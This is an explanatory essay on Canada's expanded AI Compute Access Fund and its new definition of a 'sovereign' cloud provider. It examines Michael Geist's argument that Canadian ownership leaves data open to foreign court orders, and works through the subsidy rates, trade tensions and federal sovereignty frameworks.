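# Michael Geist's critique of Canada's definition of sovereign AI compute

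## What Ottawa announced and what Michael Geist objected to

The AI Compute Access Fund is a Canadian federal programme that pays part of the cloud computing bills of smaller companies building artificial intelligence. On 26 November 2026 the government announced that the fund would grow from C$300 million to C$1 billion. It would also cover up to 80 percent of the bill, instead of 50, for companies that buy from a "sovereign" provider, meaning roughly one that Canadians own and run, with its machines and its customers' data in Canada. Five days later the law professor Michael Geist objected that this definition does well on ownership and control but falls short on data. Geist (2026) pointed out in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* that Canadian ownership does not put a company beyond the reach of American courts. A provider with operations in the United States could meet every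 Canadian requirement and still face a binding American order to hand over the data it stores.

The government had used the word "sovereign" for two years without specifying what a computing company must do to qualify. The definition applies to only one subsidy, but other programmes could copy it because it is the first.

### How the definition came about

In its 2024 budget, the government set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. It consulted more than 1,000 people and organisations that summer and launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. The strategy allocated up to C$700 million to help private companies build data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, and up to C$300 million for the Access Fund.

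Canadian ownership mattered in only some parts of the plan. The Government of Canada's web page for the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* describes the planned public supercomputer as Canadian-owned and located in Canada. The government hoped the strategy as a whole would help safeguard Canadian data and intellectual property, but it presented the Access Fund mainly as a response to high prices and scarce domestic capacity.

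In the fund's first phase, which opened in March 2025, companies could receive the same subsidy whether they bought from a Canadian-owned cloud business or the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign one, provided the machines and data stayed in Canada, according to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026), published by the business news site The Logic. Demand soon far exceeded the C$300 million, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026), and the call for proposals closed in July 2025.

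Ottawa then released a new national AI strategy, AI for All, in June 2026. The strategy states that sovereign infrastructure should operate under Canadian control and Canadian law. This went further than the fund's rules but did not define "control" for companies that sell computing. The strategy also supplied the extra C$700 million for the fund. The government pledged at the same time to bring 500 megawatts of Canadian AI computing online, measured by the electricity the data centres can draw (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). It proposed financial backing for that capacity in its November budget, according to *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (NetNewsLedger, 2026).

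Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, announced the fund's expansion in Toronto on 26 November. He named 45 more recipients from the first phase, who will share over C$52 million. That brought the fund's commitments to more than C$118 million for 89 companies, according to Riehl. He also opened the new phase's first call, for projects in health and the life sciences. That makes the question of data more concrete, because some of the first companies to use the new definition will presumably work with patient records.

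The definition appeared in an updated program guide and took a few days to attract attention. On 30 November McIntyre called it the government's clearest answer yet on what sovereign AI infrastructure means. Leela Polushin, a spokesperson for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, the department that runs the fund), told her that the definition applies only to the new subsidy. Polushin added that the underlying principle, Canadian control over capabilities and decisions critical to the national interest, is consistent. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, already wanted similar criteria for federal contracts generally. Geist published his reply on 1 December.

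### Who is objecting

Geist holds the Canada Research Chair in Internet and E-commerce Law at the University of Ottawa. He has no official role in the programme. His influence comes from two decades of commentary on Canadian internet law, including copyright, privacy, telecommunications and police access to data, and from frequent appearances before parliamentary committees. Officials and journalists read his blog, and he often examines the details of a policy before most people do.

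Geist is also unlikely to demand more economic nationalism. He was among the best-known critics of the laws that made American streaming services and platforms pay into Canadian media. In September 2026, when Canada was turning towards Europe after a falling-out with Washington, Geist (2026) warned in *Elbows Up With Europe Too* that the European Union also uses its larger market to press its rules on smaller partners, and that Canada risked swapping one source of pressure for another. He worries about who gets to make binding decisions for Canadians, whether the pressure comes from Brussels or Washington.

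Geist judges the new definition by the government's own standard. A briefing note from Shared Services Canada, the agency that runs federal information technology, divides digital sovereignty into technology, operations and data, and Geist assesses the fund on each. His complaint about data is more careful than his headline suggests. He accepts that the definition "arguably meets the standard" as the agency worded it, because Canadian courts have power over a Canadian company storing data in Canada. He is troubled that other countries' courts may also have power over the same company.

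### Compute, residency and jurisdiction

"Compute" is the processing power that AI systems need to learn from data and to do their work afterwards. It comes from specialised chips, the servers that hold them and the data centres that house the servers. Most small companies cannot afford their own, so they rent from a cloud provider, which owns the machines and lets customers use them over the internet.

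If a start-up in Toronto rented chips to train a model to find tumours in hospital scans, it would have to send the scans to the provider's machines, and the provider would then have them too. A programme about paying for processing power therefore also raised a question about data, because a company that chooses where to buy computing is choosing who will hold its records.

Now suppose the start-up picks the Canadian arm of an American cloud company. That arm is a subsidiary, a legally separate company owned by a parent company. It is registered in Canada, has Canadian staff and perhaps a data centre outside Montreal, and must obey Canadian law. But the parent normally chooses its directors and can usually tell it what to do. The subsidiary would qualify under a rule that required only a Canadian company with Canadian servers, which is more or less what the fund's rules required in 2025.

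The scans in that Montreal data centre have Canadian data residency, meaning that they are stored and processed in Canada, which anyone with access to the building could check. Data sovereignty, as the government uses the term, means that data complies with national law and stays under the country's jurisdiction and control. It depends on who can give orders about the data, which an inspector could not learn by looking at the servers. Politicians and salespeople often treat the two as the same. The term "digital sovereignty" is broader and less precise. *Digital Sovereignty* (York and Galperin, 2026), an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes the term as ubiquitous. European officials use it in arguments about cloud services, chips and platform rules, and governments elsewhere use it to claim more control over data and communications networks.

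Jurisdiction here means a court's legal power to make an order that binds a particular person or company. Courts have power over what is in their country and over companies with sufficient ties to it. An American court can therefore order a company with such ties to the United States to retrieve a record from a server in Canada and hand it over, and can punish the company for refusing.

So two countries can have jurisdiction over one hospital scan. An Ontario court may have it because the provider operates in Canada, and an American court may have it because the same provider, or a parent that controls the scan, does enough business in the United States. Neither court's power cancels the other's, which lawyers call concurrent jurisdiction. The American statute mentioned most in the Canadian debate is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers within US jurisdiction to produce data they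 control, wherever they store it. Geist says the problem is not unique to the United States, since Canada takes the same approach.

If the start-up moves its scans to a Canadian-owned provider, the data can no longer be reached through an American parent company. But if the new provider also has an office in Chicago or a data centre in Virginia, an American court may be able to make orders against it directly. Geist's objection is about these direct orders, because the fund's definition already prevents access through an American parent.

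### Why the question became urgent

None of this law is new, and an American court could have made such an order in 2019, but few Canadians outside the field would have worried much about it then. Canadian companies and public bodies had already moved much of their computing to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the world's largest cloud providers, all American, on the assumption that the United States was a close ally whose courts behaved predictably.

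That assumption weakened after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, put tariffs on Canadian goods and talked repeatedly of making Canada the 51st American state. Canada had few alternatives, since about 75 percent of its exports go to the United States. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney declared at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the rules-based international order was over. He condemned great powers for coercing smaller countries (Gillies, 2026, *Canada's Carney isn't having a bilateral meeting with Trump at G7*). In July the United States declined to renew its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. The agreement stays in force but will expire in 2036 unless all three countries extend it.

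In August, the Trump administration put 50 percent tariffs on a range of Canadian goods, from furniture to industrial machinery, under a 1930 law aimed at countries that discriminate against American commerce. Trade talks collapsed the same month. Carney blamed last-minute American demands over trade deals, cars and sovereignty, according to Miller (2026), in *Canada's Carney says US made last-minute ‘power play’ as trade talks collapse*. Canada responded in September with tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods, and the United States then banned imports of some Canadian products, including alcoholic drinks and motorcycles.

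Canada and the United States were negotiating again by the time Solomon spoke in Toronto. Carney said on 3 November that "more intense" talks had begun after a call with Trump (Karadeglija, 2026, *More intense U.S. trade negotiations have started, Carney says*). A month later, Canadian officials hoped to reach a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). Their deadline was 1 January, when Trump had threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50 percent. Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator, called the summit a logical opportunity but would not promise an agreement, and she conceded that trade might not become entirely tariff-free again. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said in late November that any arrangement would have to accommodate Canada as well.

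Digital policy is part of this quarrel. The American demands included cancelling Canada's digital services tax and the payments Canada required from streaming companies. Geist noted in September that the US government's annual list of foreign trade barriers now includes Canadian data governance. A subsidy that pays 80 percent towards a Canadian-owned cloud and 50 percent towards an American-owned one is the kind of measure Washington could add to that list. The Canadian government therefore has a reason to keep its definition narrow, as well as the more obvious political reasons to make it strict.

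The trade dispute also affects how to assess the legal risk. Tariffs give American judges no new power over Canadian data, but over the past two years Canadians have come to trust the American government less to use its existing powers with restraint. Given that loss of trust, the Canadian government may reasonably want protection against misuse that has not yet happened. How much it should spend on that protection depends on how likely the misuse is and whether the chosen rule would prevent it.

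The government and those who welcomed its definition treat Canadian ownership, decision-making and storage as the right things to pay extra for. Geist agrees that these help but denies that they determine who can get at the data. Sceptics reply that foreign court orders are a smaller danger than the debate implies and that ownership rules are the wrong tool against them. Much of the disagreement is about how much American business brings a Canadian company within reach of a US court, and whether Canadian law could stop that company from complying with the court's orders. It is also about how independent a Canadian-owned data centre can be when its chips and models come from abroad, and whether a definition that tests directly for foreign legal control would work any better.

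## The government's definition of a sovereign provider and the case for it

In its updated program guide, ISED sets four conditions for the 80 percent rate. The provider must be a Canadian corporation, have its machines in Canada, and store and process its customers' data only there. The fourth condition, as Geist quotes it, is "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority".

Only the condition on ownership and decision-making is new. The big American cloud companies can meet the other three through their subsidiaries, but they can't make those subsidiaries Canadian-owned without selling them.

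### The four conditions

Incorporation is the easiest condition to meet. It excludes hardly anyone except foreign cloud companies that sell to Canadians from abroad without a Canadian corporation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have Canadian corporations, and a newcomer can set one up by filing a form and paying a modest fee.

The word "ultimate" makes the ownership condition much stricter. If a Canadian corporation belongs to a second Canadian corporation that belongs to a company in Seattle, an official applying this test has to trace the ownership to the Seattle company. The test therefore excludes the subsidiaries of American cloud companies, which ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), the rulebook for the first phase, had expressly allowed to count as domestic.

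Neither Geist nor McIntyre reports what percentage of a provider Canadians must own. A Waterloo cloud company owned 40 percent by its Canadian founders, 15 percent by a Canadian pension fund and 45 percent by a Californian venture capital fund would pass if ISED required a Canadian majority but fail if it required two-thirds. ISED's 2025 guide for this fund did set a threshold for unincorporated Indigenous businesses, which could apply if Indigenous people owned and controlled at least 51 percent. Under Canada's Telecommunications Act, a large phone or internet carrier counts as Canadian only if Canadians hold at least 80 percent of the voting shares and 80 percent of the board seats, and foreigners do not control the company in some other way.

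Any such rule is hard to apply to publicly traded companies, because their shares change hands every day, often through funds whose clients could live anywhere. A cloud company with a Calgary head office and an all-Canadian board could become majority foreign-owned without any action by its managers. If its founders kept special shares with ten votes each, they might still control it. The phrase "ultimate Canadian ownership" doesn't make clear whether ISED would count shares or votes.

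Foreign lenders raise a similar problem. Cloud companies often borrow heavily to buy chips. A New York bank that finances a data centre in Quebec doesn't own it, but loan agreements commonly let the lender veto a sale or a large purchase, and the lender may be able to seize the machines after a default.

The words "decision-making authority" presumably cover cases like these, where Canadians own a company on paper but someone else can direct it. Geist notes that the standards for this part remain undefined, so providers have to guess which decisions count. Choosing the chief executive and approving the budget are obvious candidates. A customer with patient records may care more about who holds the administrator passwords, and a Canadian-owned provider could contract system administration out to a firm in Texas. McIntyre describes the test as covering operation and governance as well as ownership,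 which suggests that ISED cares about the company's daily operations, not only board votes.

The infrastructure condition excludes a Canadian-owned cloud that runs its customers' work on servers in Virginia, but it probably doesn't exclude a company just for also having servers there. The 2025 guide required providers to host everything "exclusively in Canada", but ISED accepted multinationals with data centres all over the world, so it plainly didn't read this as a ban on foreign data centres. It looked at where each cost arose, and a customer could split its bill between Canadian and foreign machines and claim a different rate for each part. If ISED reads the current condition the same way, a Canadian-owned provider could run a second business in the United States and still qualify for its machines at home. Geist's objection about American court orders concerns such companies.

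A harder case is a Canadian-owned company that owns no servers and resells space on an American company's machines in Montreal. A rule that the provider must operate its own infrastructure seems to exclude this company, but it is less clear whether it would exclude one with a long lease on a whole building of servers. According to the law firm Torys (2026), the government's separate programme for a public supercomputer accepts equipment that Canadian entities own or control by contract.

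The data condition excludes a provider that keeps backups in Ohio or sends overflow work abroad at busy times. It is less clear how the condition applies to workers abroad. An engineer in Bangalore who logs in to repair a server in Toronto may be able to read files that never leave Toronto.

In the first phase, ISED asked the customer, not the provider, for documents showing that a domestic provider met the criteria. That was reasonable when the criteria were incorporation and location, because a certificate and a letter would probably be enough. Ultimate ownership is harder to prove, because a small start-up can't inspect its supplier's shareholder agreements, and a private company may not want to show them to its customers. If ISED has kept the old arrangement, a public list of approved providers would help a lot.

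An American company might also buy the provider during a first-phase project, which could last up to three years. ISED would then have to either cut the customer's rate because of a sale the customer had no part in, or keep paying the sovereign rate for an American-owned cloud.

### The money and who can get it

Faisal (2026) reports in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* that the expanded fund will run until 31 March 2030. It supports projects with computing costs between C$100,000 and C$5 million. Applicants must be Canadian-incorporated companies with fewer than 500 employees that either earn revenue or have raised Series A financing, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Riehl reports that they also need a plan for selling their product and an agreement with a computing provider.

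The buyer has to be incorporated in Canada, but it gets the top rate only if the seller is Canadian-owned. Under the criteria Riehl lists, a foreign-owned start-up in Vancouver could claim 80 percent by using a Canadian-owned cloud, while a Canadian-owned start-up using Microsoft's could claim only 50 percent.

In the first phase, ISED paid up to two-thirds of the bill (the 67 percent in press reports) for computing done in Canada, whoever owned the provider, and up to half for computing done abroad. It planned to stop paying for computing done abroad on 1 April 2027. The government was already steering companies towards servers in Canada before it said anything about who should own them. The 50 percent rate that used to apply to computing done abroad now applies to American-owned servers in Canada.

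On a bill of C$1 million, the change in the customer's share looks like this:

| Provider, with machines and data in Canada | First phase: customer pays | New phase: customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned and controlled | about C$333,000 | C$200,000 |
| Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company | about C$333,000 | C$500,000 |

The new policy thus increases support for some customers and reduces it for others. A company that joined the fund in 2025 and used an American provider's servers in Montreal paid a third of its bill, while a company that makes the same choice under the new rules will pay half.

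All the money awarded so far is from the first phase. ISED aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days of the July 2025 deadline, but the first awards came more than nine months after the deadline. In May 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) announced C$66 million for 44 projects. The companies added in November include Solink, an Ottawa firm that makes surveillance technology, and myStoria, a virtual healthcare platform in Kitchener. The fund has promised its 89 companies an average of about C$1.3 million. The new definition has not yet determined any payment, because none of these awards depended on who owned the provider.

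Its first use will be in the health and life sciences call. Faisal gives 17 December as the deadline for statements of interest, and Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund* says full applications are due on 4 January 2027. Applicants therefore have three weeks from the announcement to the first deadline and less than six to the second, including Christmas. A company that has built its system on Amazon's cloud is unlikely to move it in that time. In 2025 ISED let companies apply while their computing agreement was still in progress, which would help if the rule survives. Even so, the first round may show very little about whether an 80 percent subsidy persuades companies to switch.

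### How much more a Canadian provider could charge

The two rates also make room for higher prices. Call the foreign-owned provider's price F and the sovereign provider's price S, for the same amount of computing. The customer pays half of F or a fifth of S. The two cost the customer the same when

0.2 × S = 0.5 × F, which gives S = 2.5 × F.

A sovereign provider could therefore charge up to 2.5 times as much before the customer paid more. If the American subsidiary charges C$1 million, the customer and the government each pay C$500,000. If the Canadian-owned provider charges C$2.5 million for the same work, the customer still pays C$500,000, but the government pays C$2 million. In this extreme case, taxpayers spend an extra C$1.5 million and the start-up gets no more computing.

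In the first phase, the equivalent figure for two providers in Canada was 1, since both earned the same rate. A provider in Canada could charge 1.5 times as much as one abroad without costing the customer more, because the customer paid a third of the Canadian bill and half of the foreign one. The government has since made the advantage larger and tied it to ownership.

The C$5 million limit on project costs reduces this advantage for bigger customers. ISED's 2025 guide let companies with larger bills apply, but counted only the costs within the limit. If that still holds, the most a customer can receive is C$4 million with a sovereign provider and C$2.5 million with a foreign-owned one. The full multiple of 2.5 survives only while the sovereign bill stays at or below C$5 million, which means a foreign-owned bill of C$2 million or less. Above that the customer pays every extra dollar itself:

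| Foreign-owned provider's bill | Sovereign bill that costs the customer the same | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| C$1 million | C$2.5 million | 2.5 |
| C$2 million | C$5 million | 2.5 |
| C$3 million | C$5.5 million | 1.83 |
| C$5 million | C$6.5 million | 1.3 |
| C$10 million | C$11.5 million | 1.15 |

For a company with a C$10 million computing bill, the sovereign rate is worth at most C$1.5 million more than the ordinary one, which would cover a 15 percent price difference. The definition therefore matters most to small buyers and much less to customers that could fill a large data centre on their own.

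Other rules from the first phase would also affect the calculation if ISED has kept them. ISED reimbursed companies only after they had paid the bill. A start-up that chose the C$2.5 million provider would have to pay the full amount up front and wait to get C$2 million back, which many start-ups couldn't do. ISED also didn't cover support plans or data transfer fees. Cloud companies often charge customers for moving data out, so a company leaving an American cloud might have to pay those fees itself.

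Some contributions were repayable. ISED reserved outright grants for projects with strong benefits to Canada and could offer weaker projects what amounted to a loan. A company that has to repay everything eventually pays the full price whichever provider it chooses, which leaves almost no room for a higher price.

Provincial money, however, could leave customers with little reason to ask about price. The 2025 guide allowed all levels of government together to cover up to 100 percent of eligible costs, so if a province paid the remaining 20 percent of a sovereign provider's bill, the customer would pay nothing.

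The most that Canadian-owned clouds could charge is 2.5 times the going rate, and competition among several of them would keep prices well below that. But if only one or two have the chips a customer needs, they could raise their prices and capture much of the extra subsidy. Someone who mainly wants a Canadian cloud industry might not mind, because the money would still go to Canadian providers. This would be worse for the start-ups, which the government created the fund to help with the high price of computing.

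### Why supporters want to pay more for Canadian ownership

Stan quotes Solomon's slogan for the policy, "Canadian ideas need Canadian computing power." The policy is meant to raise demand for Canadian-owned providers, which are small next to Amazon or Microsoft and struggle to match them on price or range of services. Data centres are expensive, and investors want to see paying customers before they put money in. If the government pays most of the bill for customers who choose Canadian-owned providers, the providers can sign more contracts, borrow against the income and buy more machines. Solomon made this case when he announced the new rates. Riehl quotes him as saying that more business for Canadian providers would support investment in infrastructure that Canadians own, operate and govern.

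This is an old argument for helping young industries, and its success depends on whether the industry can eventually do without the help. About C$882 million of the fund is left after the awards so far. If all of it went to customers of sovereign providers at the full 80 percent, it would support roughly C$1.1 billion of sales by March 2030, or about C$330 million a year. That is a lot of new business for small cloud companies, and it might get some Canadian-owned providers through their early years. But the subsidy can't pay for the 500 megawatts of computing the government wants to bring online, since a single large AI data centre can cost billions of dollars.

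The fund also buys less computing this way, since the same C$882 million would support about C$1.76 billion of computing at the 50 percent rate. The programme's aims in ISED's 2025 guide included cheaper computing for Canadian start-ups and support for a diverse range of suppliers so that companies could stay competitive. An 80 percent rate for Canadian-owned providers helps start-ups that are happy to use one, but a start-up that depends on a service only Google sells is worse off than it would have been in 2025.

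Supporters also want to keep public money in Canada. Just before the June strategy came out, The Logic quoted a warning that Canadian companies on foreign cloud platforms were "sending Canadian dollars offshore" and putting their most sensitive data and intellectual property outside Canadian jurisdiction. On this view, it makes little sense to tax Canadians to pay Amazon, even for servers in Montreal, because an American company gets the profits and the experience of running the business.

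The usual example is Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models. In December 2024 the federal government promised it up to C$240 million to help it buy computing power from CoreWeave's new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. CoreWeave is an American cloud business, so the programme, which had "sovereign" in its name, was going to help a Canadian AI company become a large customer of an American supplier. The C$240 million came from a different part of the compute strategy and is about twice the total that the Access Fund has so far promised to its 89 companies.

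Computing from CoreWeave's Ontario site could have satisfied the Access Fund's 2025 rules, which covered incorporation and location. It would fail the 2026 test because Americans own and control CoreWeave. This example illustrates what the ownership condition adds, but it is weaker evidence that the government made a mistake in 2024. Cohere needed many advanced chips soon, and a Canadian-owned cloud may not have been able to supply enough of them. An ownership rule at the time might have left Cohere waiting, or buying computing abroad without the subsidy.

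When an American company runs a data centre in Ontario, some of the money stays in Canada because the company pays for Canadian electricity, construction and staff. A Canadian-owned provider sends a large share of its revenue abroad to buy chips. Canadian ownership keeps more of the profit and more of the decisions at home, which could be worth paying for, but the extra money it keeps in Canada is less than the full value of the contract.

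The new rules still allow public money to go to foreign companies. A customer of a foreign-owned provider can claim up to C$2.5 million per project, and a start-up that can't find what it needs from a Canadian-owned cloud can still get half its bill paid. This moderation is part of the government's case. ISED has set a higher rate for one group of suppliers without banning the others, and its spokesperson says the definition applies only to this fund. If the definition turns out to be too loose or too strict, the damage is limited to one programme, and ISED can revise the guide before the next call.

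Vass Bednar, managing director of the Canadian Shield Institute, told McIntyre that the government's was "the clearest definition we've seen". The institute would like the government to be bolder, and has been asking for a narrower meaning of "Canadian" in federal procurement and funding programmes so that public money doesn't ultimately go to foreign firms. It had made its case for favouring Canadian suppliers to members of Parliament the week before. The Access Fund gives the institute a precedent, because if ISED can ask who ultimately owns a cloud provider before paying 80 percent of a start-up's bill, other departments could ask the same before signing contracts.

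Ownership is a sensible test for the institute's purpose. If the aim is to stop public money from ending up with foreign firms, the supplier's ownership is almost all that matters, and the guide's undefined terms are minor gaps that officials could fill by setting an ownership threshold and requiring a form. Extending the rule to federal contracts would be harder. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, Canada has promised not to discriminate against its trading partners' suppliers in many government purchases. And when a department buys cloud services for itself, the servers may hold tax returns or immigration records, so the government would need to know who else could access those files as well as who was earning the money.

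## Geist's case that the definition leaves data exposed

Geist measured the Access Fund against three branches of digital sovereignty, which he took from a February 2026 note by Shared Services Canada. Officials wrote the note to help Joël Lightbound, the minister in charge of government transformation and procurement, answer questions in Parliament. It is about the government's own computer systems and doesn't mention the fund.

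### Technology, operations and data

Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as the freedom to choose technology without relying too much on "monopolistic or foreign controlled vendors". Operational sovereignty means the government decides how its digital services run, without depending on foreign entities or letting them interfere. For data, the note requires compliance with national law and continued Canadian "jurisdiction and control".

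Geist finds the fund strongest on technology and operations. The higher subsidy should help Canadian-owned clouds grow and so reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, although he thinks Canada can't avoid relying on foreign chips, software and models. On operations, he gives the government at least partial credit for requiring Canadian decision-making authority, though it hasn't yet defined the term.

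Both verdicts may be slightly generous. His summary of technological sovereignty leaves out the word "monopolistic", so it covers only foreign vendors, while the officials also worried about dominant vendors, whoever owns them. If only one or two Canadian clouds have the chips a start-up needs, the 80 percent rate could shift its dependence from Amazon to a Canadian company with hardly any competitors.

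The data and operational branches also overlap. If an American court orders a Toronto provider to copy a customer's files and the provider's engineers have to do it, a foreign institution has interfered with how a Canadian service runs. Under the officials' wording, that is an operational problem as well as a data problem. Geist discusses such orders only under data, which makes the fund look better on operations than it otherwise would.

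Geist calls data "more complicated". He concedes that the fund arguably satisfies the officials' wording on data, but objects that Canadian jurisdiction is not exclusive.

### The argument step by step

Written out as premises and conclusions, Geist's argument is roughly this:

1. ISED pays the sovereign rate for any provider that meets its four conditions.
2. An American court can order a company to hand over records if the company has sufficient links to the United States and the records are in its possession, custody or control. Canadian ownership doesn't prevent this.
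3. Some Canadian-owned providers that could qualify for the sovereign rate have sufficient links to the United States.
4. An American court could therefore order some "sovereign" providers to hand over data that they store in Canada.
5. A country has full sovereignty over data only if no foreign court can make such an order.
6. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee data sovereignty.

Geist's description of ISED's rule is hard to dispute, because none of the four conditions concerns whether a provider does business abroad. ISED could interpret "decision-making authority" to cover foreign ties, arguing that a company under a foreign court order no longer decides for itself, but that would be a very strained reading.

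American law determines whether a provider's ownership matters and how many links to the United States are enough for its courts to demand data. However, ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026) points out that no court can make a provider decrypt data it has no means of reading. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key, the provider can give a court only scrambled text.

Encryption helps less with AI computing than with storage. In a white paper on data sovereignty and the public cloud from around 2018, the Government of Canada explained that an application normally has to decrypt data before processing it, which temporarily leaves a readable copy on the provider's machines. A start-up could store hospital scans in encrypted form, but would usually have to decrypt them to train a model. The government mentioned isolating the data in hardware as a possible remedy. Without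 such protection, a provider of AI computing probably has more access to readable data than a company that only stores backups.

The big telecommunications companies are the obvious candidates for qualifying providers with American links. They already have to meet the ownership rules in the Telecommunications Act, so they would probably pass ISED's test too. Bell, for example, sells AI computing in Canada, and in 2025 it bought Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in the northwestern United States. Whether an American subsidiary brings the Canadian parent within reach of an American court is a separate legal question, but Geist's conclusion is true if even one qualifying provider has sufficient links. The size of the problem depends on how much of the subsidised work goes to such companies.

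Most of the disagreement is over the remaining premise, about what sovereignty requires. Canadian writers on the subject define it differently. The law firm Osler, in a December 2025 article on Mondaq, took data sovereignty to mean that Canadian courts have "exclusive authority" over data in Canada. Dudoit and Labillois (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty and Federalism*, a paper for the Montreal research centre CIRANO, require only that Canadian law apply to the data, wherever it is. They don't say that other countries' laws must not apply.

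Geist concedes that the wording in Lightbound's note fits the weaker meaning more easily. But that meaning is a problem for the government, because an American company's Canadian subsidiary also satisfies it. An Ontario judge can make orders about hospital scans in Amazon's Montreal data centre just as she can about scans in a Canadian-owned one.

| Provider, with data stored in Canada | Can earn the 80 percent rate | Canadian courts have jurisdiction | Only Canadian courts have jurisdiction |
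|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian subsidiary of an American company | No | Yes | No |
| Canadian-owned, with sufficient links to the United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canadian-owned, with no significant foreign links | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Data sovereignty could mean that Canadian courts have jurisdiction, in which case the fund's 2025 rules already secured it and the new ownership condition adds nothing. It could also mean that only Canadian courts have jurisdiction, which ownership isn't enough to secure. Under either definition, the line between the 80 and 50 percent rates doesn't mark where data sovereignty begins.

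The government could point to the words "jurisdiction and control" in the note and answer that a country has less control over data when a parent company in Seattle can tell its Canadian subsidiary what to do with it. This is a reasonable middle position, and it would explain why ISED cares about ownership. But the government would still need to explain why Canada loses control when an order reaches the data through a parent company but not when the order goes straight to the Canadian provider.

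Exclusive jurisdiction wouldn't make the data secret from Americans either. The 2018 white paper noted that the United States can obtain information held in Canada through legal assistance treaties and long-standing agreements between the two countries' agencies. Canadian authorities take part in those decisions, whereas an order made directly against the provider can bypass them.

### What the Treasury Board framework adds

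Geist opens his post by saying that the definition "falls short of the standard the government sets for itself". He concedes that the definition arguably meets the wording in Lightbound's note, so he takes the standard from a paper by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration.

The Treasury Board released its digital sovereignty framework on 31 October 2025. Geist quotes its warning that neither using a Canadian supplier nor storing data in Canada can ensure that the data will be "outside the jurisdiction of foreign courts". According to the framework, the government has full legal control only if it runs the service itself or uses a provider that operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. The Canadian Press (2025) reported that this is because a provider must follow the law of every country in which it operates, and those laws can impose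 competing obligations.

This is good evidence for the legal part of Geist's argument. The federal government accepts that a Canadian supplier with Canadian servers may still be subject to a foreign court, and had accepted most of this long before. In the 2018 white paper, officials wrote that as long as a provider operating in Canada is subject to foreign law, "Canada will not have full sovereignty over its data." They added that keeping data in Canada does not stop foreign laws from applying.

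In 2018, officials considered putting a Canadian company in charge of access to a foreign provider's cloud. Their only example was in Germany, where a telecommunications company controlled access to a cloud that Microsoft had built, and they knew of no court that had tested the arrangement. They worried more about the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act than about ordinary criminal investigations, because the American government could use the act to compel a company to hand over data without telling Canada.

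The framework is weaker evidence that the government has set itself a standard, because the Treasury Board described what full legal control would take but didn't promise to achieve it. Osman (2025) reports in *New federal white paper aims to define digital sovereignty* that the white paper calls total digital autonomy impossible because the digital world is so interconnected. The government said it would aim for autonomy over its data and develop stronger guidance on where that data is kept.

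The government's own purchasing also fails to meet the condition for full control. The Canadian Press reported that the government had spent almost C$1.3 billion since 2021 on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that Amazon hosts some "mission-critical" defence applications. Shared Services Canada told Lightbound that departments are expected to give priority to computing facilities in Canada, or on federal premises abroad, for sensitive electronic information, which is a rule about residency. The agency is also buying a "sovereign Canadian cloud" for federal use and says the process favours providers that Canadians own and control, a criterion that seems much like ISED's test.

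The same note ranks the government's hosting options by degree of sovereignty. Government-owned data centres offer "maximum sovereignty", while public cloud services offer less control but are easier to expand. An official could use this reasoning to defend ISED's definition as an improvement on the 2025 rules without claiming that it removes all foreign power over the data.

Geist is right that the definition leaves some data open to foreign courts, and he can cite the government's own lawyers and technologists in support. His opening charge, that Ottawa holds start-ups' suppliers to a lower standard than its own, goes further than the framework supports. The definition falls short of what the Treasury Board says full legal control requires, but the government doesn't demand full legal control for much of its own data either. A critic could fairly say that this makes matters worse, though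 that is a different complaint from Geist's.

### Whether a rule for government data applies to start-ups

One objection to this argument is that the Treasury Board was writing about federal data, whereas the Access Fund pays for computing by private companies. The Government of Canada's *Data sovereignty* (2025) web page lists the framework under digital sovereignty in government operations. Lightbound's note likewise defines digital sovereignty as the federal government's ability to manage its own systems and information. Dudoit and Labillois list "the broader economy" among the things the framework leaves out.

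Geist acknowledges that the note describes the government's approach to "its own data and services". There are good reasons to treat government data differently from company data. A foreign government that obtains Canadian defence plans or negotiating positions can use them against the whole country, and most start-ups hold nothing comparable. A studio that trains a model on its own drawings has little to fear from an American prosecutor. Canadian privacy law generally lets private companies store even personal information abroad if they stay responsible for protecting it. If ISED demanded exclusive Canadian jurisdiction for every subsidised project, it would require more of these companies than the law does when they receive no subsidy.

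But a court's power over a provider doesn't depend on who the customer is. If Bell or another company has to obey an American order about a federal department's files, it has to obey a similar order about a start-up's files. The framework's description of the law therefore applies equally to the Access Fund and to government purchasing, although its judgement about how much control is desirable applies only to federal data.

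The government has also promised data sovereignty to the private sector. ISED describes a related programme, the AI Compute Challenge, as a way of securing domestic data centres "that uphold data sovereignty". Shannon (2026), in *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty*, quotes the phrase on a website that campaigns against a data centre project in Alberta. The programme supported Cohere's purchase of computing from CoreWeave, an American company, so ISED evidently wasn't using the term to mean freedom from American jurisdiction. Still, private companies told that a programme upholds data sovereignty can reasonably ask what protection they are getting.

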